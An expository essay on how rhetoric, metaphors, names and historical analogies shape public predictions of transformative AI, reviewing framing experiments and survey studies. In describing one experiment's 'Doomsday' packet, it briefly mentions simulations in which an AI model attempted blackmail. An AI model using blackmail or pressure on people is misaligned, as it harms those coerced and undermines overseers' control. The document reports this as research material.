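# Rhetoric and Framing in Public Predictions of Transformative AI

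## What a public prediction does and how its effect is measured

A public prediction of transformative AI is a statement, made to a general audience, that artificial intelligence will (or will not) change society on a very large scale, often with a date attached. Company heads, researchers, campaigners, journalists and sceptics make such predictions in essays, interviews, books and testimony to legislators. Audiences cannot yet check whether a prediction is true, so they judge it by who makes it, how well it fits what they already believe, and how the speaker words it. The wording includes metaphors, historical comparisons, stories, dates, caveats and words such as "inevitable". Scholars of rhetoric and framing ask what these choices do in a text and whether they change what readers believe. These questions need different evidence, and a scholar who has answered the first can easily assume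 an answer to the second.

### Forecasts, scenarios, promises and warnings

The word "prediction" covers four kinds of statement. A forecast gives the chance of an event, or its expected date, and anyone can check it later. A scenario is a detailed account of one way the future could unfold. *Defining scenario* (2018), which drew on earlier definitions in the planning literature, defines it as a possible and plausible story about the future that refers to outside forces. The definition does not require the story to be the most likely one, and planners commonly write several that cannot all come true. A promise commits the speaker, at least loosely, to bringing about the future it describes. A warning describes a future that the speaker wants to prevent, so if the warning succeeds, that future does not happen.

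Public writing about AI mixes these. When the head of an AI company announces that AI will do most office work by 2030, the word "will" makes the sentence both a forecast about technology and a promise about a product. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), a news item about an experiment on job fears, calls the same short texts "forecasts" in one place and "warnings" in another. Sometimes the mixing is deliberate. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the policy research organisation RAND, advise governments to use AI forecasts as scenarios, as defence planners do when they prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. That is sensible advice for planners, but newspaper readers are worse placed, because a story with a date in it looks like a forecast,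 and if the date passes the writer can reply that it was only a scenario.

### What the terms mean

The names for what is predicted are just as unsteady. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI as AI that brings about a transition at least comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser, in *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, says that most people underestimate this definition because it reminds them of the "fourth industrial revolution", which usually means something far smaller. He charted six measures of human power and well-being across recorded history and found that they changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death or the two world wars. A reader who takes "transformative" to mean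 "important" is therefore accepting a much weaker claim than the forecaster is making.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human ability across most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all of them. Karnofsky meant transformative AI to be the more inclusive term, since AI might remake an economy without matching people at everything. Definitions of AGI vary a good deal, and the variation moves the dates. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median estimate gave even odds by 2047 of machines that outperform humans at every task, and even odds of the full automation of labour only by 2116. Many readers would take these for the same event. (By early 2026, prediction markets and models based on computing power put their central estimates for AGI in the 2030s.)

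People can agree on what a model does and still disagree about whether to call it AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) recounts that when researchers claimed in 2023 to see "sparks" of AGI in an early frontier model, their critics largely accepted what the model did but disputed whether it counted. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that some commercial models have already reached a kind of AGI. News writing can add to the confusion. In the opinion piece *“AI” discourse as misinformation*, Kaiser complained that journalists write just "AI" for both the chatbots people use and the general intelligence of films, which leaves readers to picture the kind in films.

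An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will arrive. The most informative timelines give probabilities for several dates, such as 10 per cent by 2028, 40 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2040. The forecaster also has to specify what will arrive. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, perhaps inside one company, from its deployment in ordinary products and from measurable effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

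### One claim in six forms

Take the claim that AI able to do most office work will exist by 2030. It concerns capability only: such a system could exist in 2030 while most offices carried on as before. A speaker could put it to the public in any of these ways (the figure and the people are invented):

- **Bare probability:** There is a 40 per cent chance that AI able to do most office work will exist by 2030.
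- **Metaphor:** By 2030 there will be a new colleague in the office, one who never goes home.
- **Story:** One morning in March 2030 a claims handler in Leeds opens her queue and finds it empty. The system cleared it overnight, and wrote the letters too.
- **Certainty:** AI will be able to do most office work by 2030. I have no doubt about it.
- **Hedged claim:** If progress keeps its recent pace, AI may be able to do most office work by about 2030, though it could take a good deal longer.
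- **Inevitability claim:** AI able to do most office work is coming by 2030, whatever anyone decides.

The versions differ in content as well as in tone. The bare probability implies that the event will more likely than not miss the date, while the certain version states that it will happen. The story gives no probability at all. The inevitability claim also implies that the outcome doesn't depend on human choice. A person could be certain of the outcome and still reject that implication, because firms and governments are choosing to pay for it. If readers worry more after the certain version than after the bare probability, the reason may be that they understood the difference in content.

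### Frames

To isolate the effect of framing, researchers hold the facts fixed and change only the presentation. *Framing* (Entman, 1993) describes the best-known example, an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease that threatened 600 people. One had a certain outcome, and the other was a gamble with the same expected result. When the experimenters said the certain option would save 200 people, 72 per cent of participants chose it, compared with 22 per cent when they said 400 people would die under it.

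In Entman's definition, which has become a standard one, to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable, in a way that promotes a particular reading. A frame can define a problem, name its cause, pass a moral judgement or recommend a remedy, though a single text need not do all four. His example was the cold war frame in American news, which identified foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them and recommended support for the other side. What a frame omits can matter as much as what it includes. In the office example, the tireless colleague frame emphasizes cooperation and omits the wage bill. The inevitability claim omits prevention as a possible remedy and leaves only adaptation.

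### Why plausibility and probability come apart

Perceived plausibility is how far an audience treats a described future as something that could really happen. It depends partly on whom people associate with. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), a study of how people make sense of AI, uses the sociological term "discursive opportunity structures" for the conditions that make an idea seem realistic to a certain group at a certain time. A person's sense that something could happen can also differ from the probability they would write down.

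*The Alternative-Outcomes Effect* (Windschitl and Wells, 1998) showed this with an imaginary raffle in which every participant held 21 of the 88 tickets, a 23.9 per cent chance of winning. In one version, five rivals held between 12 and 15 tickets each; in the other, a single rival held 52. One group rated their chances in words, from impossible (0) to certain (10), and averaged 6.1 against the evenly matched rivals and 5.3 against the dominant one. A separate group answered on a percentage scale, where 3 stood for 30 per cent, and their averages hardly differed (3.3 and 3.1). Windschitl and Wells conclude that people can know the odds and still judge an outcome's likelihood intuitively, by comparing it with its strongest single rival. Their earlier work, *Measuring Psychological Uncertainty*, suggests that the format of the question matters because numeric questions prompt deliberate calculation,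 while verbal ones leave room for intuition.

They also describe an experiment closer to forecasting. Participants read that a doctor had put a traveller's chance of catching a mild form of malaria at 30 per cent. They felt surer that she would catch it if the trip was to India than if it was to Hawaii, although the doctor's figure was for that specific trip. If people respond to predictions about technology the same way, two readers could accept the same 40 per cent chance for office AI while only one of them found it real enough to plan for.

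Ordinary readers, however, may not distinguish "plausible" from "probable". In *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025) asked 264 people for high and low future values of British house prices and Covid deaths, requesting "probable" values from some, "plausible" values from others and "surprising" values from the rest. "Surprising" produced clearly wider ranges. "Plausible" and "probable" produced similar ones, with a small difference for house prices and no reliable difference for deaths, and a follow-up questionnaire found that participants understood the two words in much the same way. Scenario specialists do distinguish them. *Plausibility indications in future scenarios* (2013), for example, calls a scenario plausible enough when the evidence makes it "occurrable", whatever its odds. A pollster who asks the public "how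 plausible is this?" may therefore be collecting probability judgments, and measures of worry, felt certainty or willingness to prepare are likely to be more informative.

### Three kinds of evidence

Close reading can show that an essay leaves out an alternative, or raises a risk and then drops it, and others can check the passage. Anthis and colleagues used computers to extend the method to 371,312 newspaper articles and about 1.4 million Twitter posts, and also interviewed AI professionals. But Entman cautioned that a frame in a text does not guarantee any influence on its readers. In *The Compulsory Imaginary*, a close reading of two chief executives' essays, Barkett (2026) says that the method cannot establish how audiences receive the essays.

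Survey experiments are the main tool for measuring how a public prediction affects readers. The researcher randomly assigns people to read different texts, so that the groups start out alike on average in age, politics, temperament and everything else. Any later difference between the groups beyond what chance would produce then comes from the text. Simply comparing people who read alarming articles with people who don't would prove little, because anxious people may seek out such articles. A control group, which reads no text or a neutral one, shows how people would have answered anyway.

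The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang used this design on 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that experts expected AI to replace workers in many professions by 2026, 2030 or 2060, while a control group received no date. According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), nearer dates generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for policies such as a universal basic income. Taken together, though, the three texts raised concern about technological unemployment above the control group's level, an effect the study could not have detected without that group.

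A null result, meaning that researchers found no reliable difference, is informative only if the study could have found one. Derbyshire and colleagues worked out beforehand that they needed 249 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of their three wordings. For two groups, a common rule of thumb is

n ≈ 16 / d²

where n is the number of people in each group and d is the difference between the group averages, divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers scatter). A d of 0.4 calls for 100 people per group, and a d of 0.1 for 1,600. Menon and Zhang had about 610 per group, if the groups were equal, which suffices for a d of roughly 0.16. Their null result on dates thus counts against a large effect and leaves room for a small one. The raffle study had only about 48 people per version, so its flat percentages cannot exclude a modest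 shift. The stronger support for Windschitl and Wells comes from their four further experiments, in which felt certainty, concern and choices moved in the same direction.

To detect an effect, an experiment needs more than a large sample. Participants must take in the text, and the questions must be able to measure a change in opinion. One safeguard is to include a text strong enough to move almost anyone, as researchers testing human-like language about AI did with a passage on AI's dangers. Timing is another problem, because most of these experiments measure opinion minutes after a single reading, whereas people encounter public predictions over years, from many speakers who contradict one another.

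Polls repeated over years do capture that longer exposure, but they cannot show what caused a change in opinion. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that the Sentience Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, found Americans significantly more concerned about AI in 2023 than in 2021. ChatGPT and a great many news stories and predictions came out in between, and the poll cannot separate their effects. The answers may also not reflect firm views. In the same research, the median public estimate was two years for AI with "general intelligence" and five for "human-level AI", although many writers use the two terms interchangeably. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), a survey of 1,026 people in Sweden with a response rate of 25 per cent, found that 28.4 per cent expected AGI, and cautions that it is unclear how informed such guesses are.

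Small changes in wording can also make answers in a long-running survey series hard to compare. Between 1983 and 2003, the US National Science Foundation asked Americans eight times whether computers and factory automation would create more jobs than they eliminated. The research group GovAI later repeated the question in *Trend across time*, but asked about "automation and AI" instead. The original question gave no time frame, so GovAI also randomly assigned respondents to different versions of the time frame. A difference between the old and new answers could come from changed opinions, the new phrase or the added time frame, and random assignment isolates only the effect of the time frame.

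## Metaphors, names and frames for AI

Replacing "factory automation" with "AI" in a poll question changes what respondents picture. Forecasters do this more openly when they call AI a tool, a mind or a genie. Critics of such language usually assume it changes what the public believes about AI's future. The best-known tests of that assumption used texts about crime, and researchers have since run similar tests with texts about AI.

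### How a metaphor carries an inference

In *Metaphors We Live By* (1980), the linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued that people reason about abstract things in terms of concrete ones, and that the metaphors in their speech reflect this. On their view, people who "digest" information are thinking of ideas as food. Brugman, Burgers and Vis (2019), in *Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts*, illustrate the theory with two ways of talking about the economy.

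A commentator who speaks of an "economic storm" compares the economy to the weather, which listeners already know. Listeners match the storm to the recession, and the people caught in it to workers and firms. They then apply what they know about storms, including that nobody can stop one, and conclude that governments can only wait, though the commentator never said so. Listeners who hear of a "debt virus" reason in the same way, but because viruses have treatments, they may conclude that a competent government could cure the problem. The match is never complete, and a listener absorbed in the comparison may overlook the differences, such as the fact that governments help to cause recessions but not storms.

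In *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, AI law scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 comparisons for AI and the policy questions each tends to raise. One comparison is to a tool. A tool does nothing until someone uses it, so a listener can easily imagine misuse, breakdown and faster work, and will blame the user or the manufacturer when something goes wrong. A tool also never pursues an aim that nobody gave it, so a sceptic who calls AI "just a tool" is predicting that AI won't either, even though the phrase sounds like a description.

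Calling an AI system a "mind" suggests that it learns, understands and wants things, and a listener may begin to wonder whether it could lie or suffer. Human abilities also tend to come together, so someone who can pass a law exam can usually keep a diary in order. A listener who assumes the same of AI will expect a chatbot with one impressive skill to have the others too, and AI that matches people at everything will seem close.

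Comparing AI to an alien suggests an intelligence without human motives, which makes deception and baffling behaviour easy to imagine. A popular version among AI researchers is the shoggoth, a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's horror fiction. They draw it wearing a smiley-face mask, which stands for a chatbot's friendly manner. Unlike aliens, AI systems are built by companies, which could build them differently.

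A genie grants a wish exactly as its master words it, often to the master's regret. Writers use the genie to explain how a powerful AI system could do great damage without malice, by pursuing a badly specified goal. The comparison also suggests that the power will come all at once, since there are no weaker early genies for people to practise on.

In the Greek myth, Pandora opens a container and releases evils for good. A warning built on the myth concerns a single act that nobody can reverse, so the only safe course is to leave the box shut. The genie's master can at least try to word the wish better. A writer who invokes Pandora could therefore lead readers to favour a ban, while one who sees the same odds of disaster but invokes the genie could lead them to favour research on how to specify goals.

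### The crime experiments

To find out whether readers actually draw these inferences, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011), in *Metaphors We Think With*, first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal virus infecting a city or a literal wild beast preying on one. People who imagined the virus wanted to trace its source and prevent its spread, while those who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then kill or cage it.

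The researchers then gave 485 students a short report on rising crime in an invented city, Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast "preying on" the city and "lurking in" every neighbourhood, and the other half read that it was a virus "infecting" the city and "plaguing" every neighbourhood. Both versions gave the same crime statistics. When asked what Addison should do, 74 per cent of the beast group proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher sentences, compared with 56 per cent of the virus group. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools. Only 3 per cent of the students identified the metaphor as the part of the report that had influenced them, and most pointed to the statistics.

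In further experiments, changing only one word in the opening sentence ("beast" or "virus") still produced a gap, 71 per cent against 54. The gap disappeared (64 and 65 per cent) when participants merely supplied a synonym for one of the words and then read a report with no metaphor in it, so apparently people had to apply the word to crime before it affected their answers. When the metaphor was in the first sentence, 40 per cent of the beast group and 22 per cent of the virus group chose to look further into policing or prisons. Thibodeau and Boroditsky found no effect when the metaphor was in the last sentence, and they concluded that a metaphor works by shaping how readers take in what follows it. In a later paper, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, they reported the effect even among people who could not remember which metaphor they had read.

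Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) identified gaps in this design in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*. Without a neutral text, nobody could tell which metaphor had influenced people, or whether either had changed their earlier views. The report also contained phrases such as "defense systems have weakened", which might have reinforced both metaphors. Steen and colleagues therefore added a version that opened "Crime is a problem" and versions without these phrases, and in two of their four experiments they asked for policy preferences both before and after reading.

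They found no effect of the metaphor in any of the four experiments. The first three had about 250 participants each, too few to detect a small effect, so the team ran a fourth with 1,026. On a scale from 0 (a participant's top two choices were both reforms) to 2 (both were enforcement), the beast group averaged 1.05, the virus group 1.09 and the "problem" group 1.10. Reading about crime did move opinion toward enforcement. In the American experiment that measured opinion twice, the average rose from 0.75 to 1.15, whatever the wording.

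Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015) that one answer option had changed meaning. Both teams had counted neighbourhood watch programmes as enforcement, but a new sample in 2014 rated them closer to reform. After reclassifying the option, Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined the relevant part of the fourth experiment with a new experiment and found that 34.0 per cent of beast readers chose enforcement, against 29.6 per cent of virus readers. This result is fragile, because the same data showed the opposite pattern under the old classification.

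Their other new experiment avoided the difficulty by letting its 521 participants choose only between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0 per cent of those who read that crime was a beast and 53.4 per cent of those who read that it was a virus. The gap was about 8 points, compared with 18 in the first study. Republicans and Democrats were 22 points apart in this experiment, although Thibodeau and Boroditsky had written in 2011 that a metaphor could divide people more than party did.

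Brugman and colleagues combined 91 experiments, with 34,783 participants in all, that compared a political text that used a metaphor with one that didn't. The 2011 crime experiments did not qualify because they lacked a neutral text. The average effect was d = 0.11, or about a ninth of a standard deviation. In experiments that varied metaphorical words, it was only 0.04. On a question that splits people evenly, an effect of 0.04 is a shift of roughly two percentage points. By the rule of thumb given earlier, an experimenter would need some 10,000 people per group to detect it.

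The effect was larger, at 0.22, when experimenters varied the underlying concept, for instance by covering an election as a contest of tactics. Such a text may contain no metaphorical words, but it often reports different things, such as poll standings instead of policies, so part of the effect may come from the content. These modest averages may still be somewhat too high, since experiments in journals averaged 0.13 and those in theses and conference papers averaged 0.05.

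One result gives more support to concerns about metaphors in predictions. Metaphorical words had little effect on attitudes, such as support for a policy, but in 16 experiments that measured beliefs, such as who was to blame or how serious a threat was, the average effect was 0.27. This estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 0.06 to 0.48. People make public predictions mainly to influence beliefs. In their review of the field, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024), whose team includes Thibodeau, call framing powerful but say its effects "are not inevitable", because people can always reframe an issue for themselves.

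### Human-like language about AI

Critics of writing about AI object most often to language that likens AI to people. Saying that a chatbot "hallucinates", for example, may suggest that it perceives things. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether such wording changes readers' views. They analysed 815 responses from Americans without a background in computer science, after excluding people who failed a reading test.

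Each participant answered questions about AI, read a packet of seven or eight pages drawn from three published articles, and then answered more questions. Two packets explained large language models, the systems behind chatbots, and two explained recommendation systems such as those of Netflix and Amazon. For each subject, the researchers wrote one version in human-like terms and one in plain terms, with the same content. For instance, the human-like version states that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version refers to "the mechanisms behind them". The fifth packet, called Doomsday, consisted of unedited excerpts about the dangers of AI from a survey of catastrophic risks, a news feature on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google, and an account of simulations in which a model attempted blackmail.

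The table gives the average change from before to after on three of the thirteen outcomes, all on five-point scales.

| Packet | Participants | AI's effect on society (higher is more positive) | Confidence in safety testing | Agreement that people may lose control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | 175 | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, plain | 162 | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
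| Recommendation systems, human-like | 191 | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | 190 | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| Doomsday | 97 | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

Hou and colleagues judged the results with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predict the data:

BF₁₀ = p(data | there is an effect) / p(data | there is no effect)

A value of 5 means the data are five times more likely if the effect exists than if it doesn't. The inverse, BF₀₁, measures support for no effect, which an ordinary significance test cannot do. The researchers treated values above 3 as moderate evidence, values above 10 as strong evidence, and values between 1/3 and 3 as inconclusive.

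When the researchers combined the results for language models and recommendation systems and compared human-like with plain wording, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes, with factors between 3.8 and 9.2. One of the twelve was a forecast of whether AI will be at least as good as human doctors at managing treatment in 10 to 20 years. The evidence was inconclusive for the thirteenth, the same forecast about teachers. When the researchers analysed the two subjects separately, the evidence favoured no effect on seven outcomes for language models and ten for recommendation systems, and was inconclusive on the rest.

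How strongly a Bayes factor favours "no effect" depends on how large an effect the researchers expected. Hou and colleagues set this at an eighth of each scale, or half a point on a five-point scale. When they halved it, the results still favoured no effect for only two outcomes for language models and three for recommendation systems, and the rest became inconclusive. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a sizeable effect of human-like wording, but it does not rule out an effect as small as the one Brugman and colleagues found for metaphorical words.

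Readers of the Doomsday packet took a more negative view of AI's effect on society (BF₁₀ = 147,324) and lost confidence in safety testing (BF₁₀ = 37). A single reading can therefore change opinions, so the method alone does not explain why human-like wording failed to change them. The evidence favoured no change on three other outcomes, including expectations about AI replacing human work, and was inconclusive on eight.

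Surprisingly, one of those eight was the fear of losing control. This is probably because the later questions described more extreme possibilities, such as people being unable to turn off an advanced AI. Agreement fell in every group, but least among those who had read about the dangers. Hou and colleagues tested only the change within the Doomsday group. Comparing it with the other four groups would probably have shown a larger effect of the packet on all three outcomes in the table.

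The researchers also asked participants to describe a conversation between a person and a chatbot, and used a language model to count the human-like phrases. Participants who read the doomsday text used more of these phrases after reading it. The researchers call the evidence strong, but its Bayes factor of 2.67 falls within the range they had defined as inconclusive.

### Texts that argue for hope or danger

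The Doomsday packet differed from the others in its claims, its examples and the standing of the people it quoted. Other experiments with AI texts have also varied the argument along with the wording. In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman and colleagues tested two frames in a nationally representative online survey. People who read about AI as "social progress" supported it more than people who read about it as a "Pandora's box". The comparison doesn't show whether the hopeful text raised support or the ominous one lowered it. Pictures of virtual assistants, personal robots or menacing film AIs made no difference by themselves, but they changed the effect of the text beside them.

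In 2025 Risa Palm, Justin Kingsland and Toby Bolsen reported a similar experiment in *Science Communication*. They used articles about AI's benefits or its risks and found that framing affected support for developing AI. Hou and colleagues cite that result as a reason for including a packet on danger.

So changing a text's argument can move opinion, but rewording the same argument has had little detectable effect. This suggests that when someone warns about AI, the Pandora's box metaphor matters less than the argument it accompanies. The conclusion is provisional because none of these experiments varied the metaphor while keeping an argument for danger the same. Comparing AI to a genie might help readers understand an argument about badly specified goals that they would otherwise not follow, and a test with neutral explanatory articles could not detect that.

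### The metaphors people choose

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ... because ...", so participants supplied their own metaphors rather than reading ones chosen by experimenters. Between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 people in each of twelve months and collected 11,790 usable metaphors. They used software that groups texts of similar meaning to help sort most of these into 20 common types, including the tool, the brain, the friend, the god and the thief.

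A language model then scored each answer for how human-like, warm and competent it made AI seem. Over the period, scores rose by 34 per cent for human-likeness and 41 per cent for warmth. Together, the metaphors and scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. People tended to trust AI more if they compared it to a brain or a god, and less if they called it a thief.

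These are correlations, and the influence could run in either direction. Someone who fears for their job may call AI a thief because they already distrust it. The rise in warmth came while many Americans were trying chatbots, and pleasant experiences could have changed both their metaphors and their trust. The data are still useful to forecasters because they show how differently people picture AI. A reader who pictures a library will understand a prediction that AI will soon "run" a company differently from a reader who pictures a god.

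### Metaphors in policy and law

The strongest argument that metaphors matter is that they affect institutions. In his review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas argues that they influence which inventions attract money, which risks scholars study, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials approach those problems, and how judges apply the law. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell similarly argued in a 2024 essay in *Science* that metaphors affect how far people trust AI systems, how scientists study them, and how courts treat them.

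Maas's legal examples are persuasive because lawyers argue openly about which comparison is right. In lawsuits over image generators, artists called the programs sophisticated collage tools that store compressed copies of their work. Others replied that the programs are more like an inspector who takes every possible measurement of a painting and keeps no copy. A judge who accepts the collage comparison is more likely to find that the companies infringed copyright. Similarly, a chatbot company in the United States may be liable for false statements if the chatbot resembles an author, but may escape liability if it resembles a search engine.

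The survey experiments don't contradict this. They measure small shifts in the average opinion of many readers, whereas a single judge may have to choose between two comparisons, and that choice can decide the case.

Maas's historical evidence is weaker. He notes that the American military came to describe the internet as "cyberspace", a domain of conflict alongside land, sea, air and space, and that this supported the creation of US Cyber Command. But a military that already wanted a larger role online had good reason to prefer that word, and we can't observe what would have happened if it had chosen another. Maas also cites the 2011 crime experiment, and fairly adds that most participants still chose enforcement, even among those who read a description of crime as a virus. Cheng and colleagues cite the same line of research as proof that metaphors can change behaviour. The later studies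 make that research much weaker support for either argument.

Experimenters may have tested the wrong metaphors. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion* (2017), a systematic review, found that the metaphors scholars identify in close readings of political texts are typically more negative and more extreme than the ones researchers test on participants. Similarly, a mild change of verb in an explainer about chatbots is much less extreme than comparing AI to a demon or a shoggoth.

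### Names as frames

Writers who avoid every metaphor still have to name the technology. In the experiment by Hou and colleagues, both versions of the language-model packet contained the terms "AI" and "deep learning", so the experiment could not measure the effect of those names.

The computer scientist John McCarthy introduced the term "artificial intelligence" in 1955, in a proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. In a televised debate in 1973, he recalled inventing it while trying to get money for the workshop. He and the mathematician Claude Shannon had earlier collected papers under the title "automata studies", and to his disappointment most contributors wrote about automata. This time, he said, he wanted a name that openly stated the goal of human-level intelligence. After seventy years of use, the term has become an ordinary label, and people now apply it to products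 without asking whether the goal has been met.

In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* that his colleagues gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, then took the names as evidence of the abilities. He called these names "wishful mnemonics" and recommended replacing them with a meaningless label such as G0034, to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that the program understood something. McDermott worried mainly that researchers would mislead themselves, which survey experiments on the public do not test.

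Maas describes a case in which a name, or the lack of one, coincided with a different course of research. In the early 1950s Soviet ideologues attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and philosophers rejected the comparison between people and machines. Soviet scientists came to treat computers as "tools to think with", and the Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987. The American government spent about a billion dollars between 1983 and 1993 on a programme to build "machines that think". But official ideology influenced both the vocabulary and the choice of projects, so the name may have contributed little on its own.

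Maas also calls "intelligence" a suitcase word, one that people use with several competing meanings. This is a practical problem in law, because courts in many countries give terms their ordinary meaning. A statute that mentions "transformative AI" could cover something quite different from what forecasters intend.

In September 2026 President Trump renamed AI "super intelligence". Forecasters reserve that word for AI far more capable than the best humans, but the president's term also covers chatbots and spam filters. Some people may conclude that the AI in the forecasts already exists. Others may get so used to the word that a warning about superintelligence sounds like a complaint about ordinary software. Polls taken after that month's warnings from AI insiders cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of the warnings.

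The closest experimental evidence suggests that the new name would have a modest effect on opinion. Hou and colleagues mention two earlier studies of AI products, one on human-like descriptions and one on labelling a car's AI "trustworthy" or "reliable", and neither found an overall effect on people's judgements. The name could matter more in a law or treaty, where officials would have to decide which systems count as "super intelligence" and which rules apply to them.

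## Historical analogies and trend lines

Calling AI a genie or a mind suggests how it might behave, but not when it will arrive or how much it will change the world. To predict those, forecasters usually look to the past. Some compare AI with an earlier technology and expect it to follow a similar course. Others plot recent progress on a chart and extend the line. Both methods tie predictions to real events, and in both the result depends largely on which comparison or trend line the forecaster chooses.

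### How an analogy becomes a forecast

In 1983 the psychologist Dedre Gentner proposed a theory of analogy called structure mapping, in which people match the objects in a familiar case with those in a new one, carry over the relations between them, and ignore most other features. Physicists who compared the atom to the solar system matched the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets. They carried over the idea that light bodies circle a heavy one that attracts them, but not the sun's heat or colour. Gentner argued that people prefer relations that form a connected system, especially a causal one. Someone who has matched the first few steps of a causal chain will therefore predict that the remaining steps will follow.

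Commentators on AI often take their causal argument from the economic historian Paul David, who compared computers with electric motors in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. The first factories to electrify often replaced the engine but kept the shafts, so they gained little. The large gains came once owners gave each machine its own motor and could arrange the machines to suit the work. American power stations began supplying customers in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of American factories' mechanical power. They took roughly another two decades to reach half.

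The analogy compares AI systems to motors, offices to factories, and existing office procedures to shafts. It implies that firms will gain little from AI until they reorganise around it, which could take decades.

The Manhattan Project suggests a much faster course. In the summer of 1942, the US Army took charge of the effort to build an atomic bomb, and it tested one in July 1945. The project cost about two billion dollars. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, compared it with the government AI project he expected.

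The table applies both histories to the example of AI that can do most office work. The starting points for AI are assumptions.

| Historical interval | Length | Assumed start for AI | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| First power stations to half of factory power (1882 to about 1920) | 38 years | ChatGPT's release, 2022 | 2060 |
| Under 5 per cent of factory power to half (1899 to about 1920) | 21 years | Today, if AI does about 5 per cent of office work | 2047 |
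| Discovery of nuclear fission to first bomb test (1938 to 1945) | 6.6 years | ChatGPT's release, 2022 | 2029 |
| Army takeover to first bomb test (1942 to 1945) | 3 years | A crash programme starting now | 2029 |

Changing the historical case moves the predicted date by up to three decades, and changing the starting point moves the electrification date by 13 years. The dates also refer to different events. The Manhattan Project timeline ends with the first working device, whereas David measured how far a working technology had spread. Transformative AI could therefore be developed by 2029 and widely deployed by 2060, in which case both dates would be right.

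### Irrelevant reminders

Ideally, forecasters would choose a historical case by asking which of its causes also apply to AI, but experiments published by the psychologist Thomas Gilovich in 1981 suggest that people choose less carefully. He asked political science students how the United States should respond to an imaginary crisis in which an aggressive state threatened a small democracy. Some read a version with incidental reminders of the Second World War, such as refugees fleeing in boxcars and a briefing in Winston Churchill Hall. Others read a version in which the refugees fled in small boats and the briefing took place in Dean Rusk Hall, named after the secretary of state during the Vietnam War.

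None of these details affected the merits of intervening. Even so, students whose version recalled the 1930s, when Britain and France appeased Hitler at Munich, recommended a more forceful response than those whose version recalled Vietnam. The two groups gave similar ratings when asked how closely the crisis resembled each war, so they apparently did not notice the influence.

A later experiment by Gentner and two colleagues helps explain this. People who read a series of stories were mostly reminded of earlier ones with similar characters and objects, but when asked which stories matched best, they preferred those with the same causal structure. Superficial features bring a case to mind, and people judge its relevance better once they compare the cases. A secret laboratory in the desert might similarly remind readers of the atomic bomb, regardless of the work done there. Gilovich's students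 chose a policy rather than a date, though, so his result is only indirect evidence about technology forecasts.

### Which features matter

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, is the most prominent forecast based on slow adoption. Published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, it uses "normal" in a sense that includes electricity and the internet, and contrasts this with treating AI as a separate species. At a debate in May 2025, which *Existential and/or Normal Technology* summarises, Kapoor argued that industries would need decades to restructure around AI. His opponent was Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. Lifland called Kapoor's view plausible but thought it more likely that there would soon be AI workers much faster than people. In his scenario, profit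 and the rivalry between the United States and China overcome many of the obstacles.

Kapoor and Narayanan restated their position in November 2026 in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with the AI policy researcher Rishi Bommasani. They call AI "transformative", expect it to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. They still expect human and organisational change to set the pace. The central argument is the same as in 2025, though a reader who took "normal" to mean "minor" would see a retreat.

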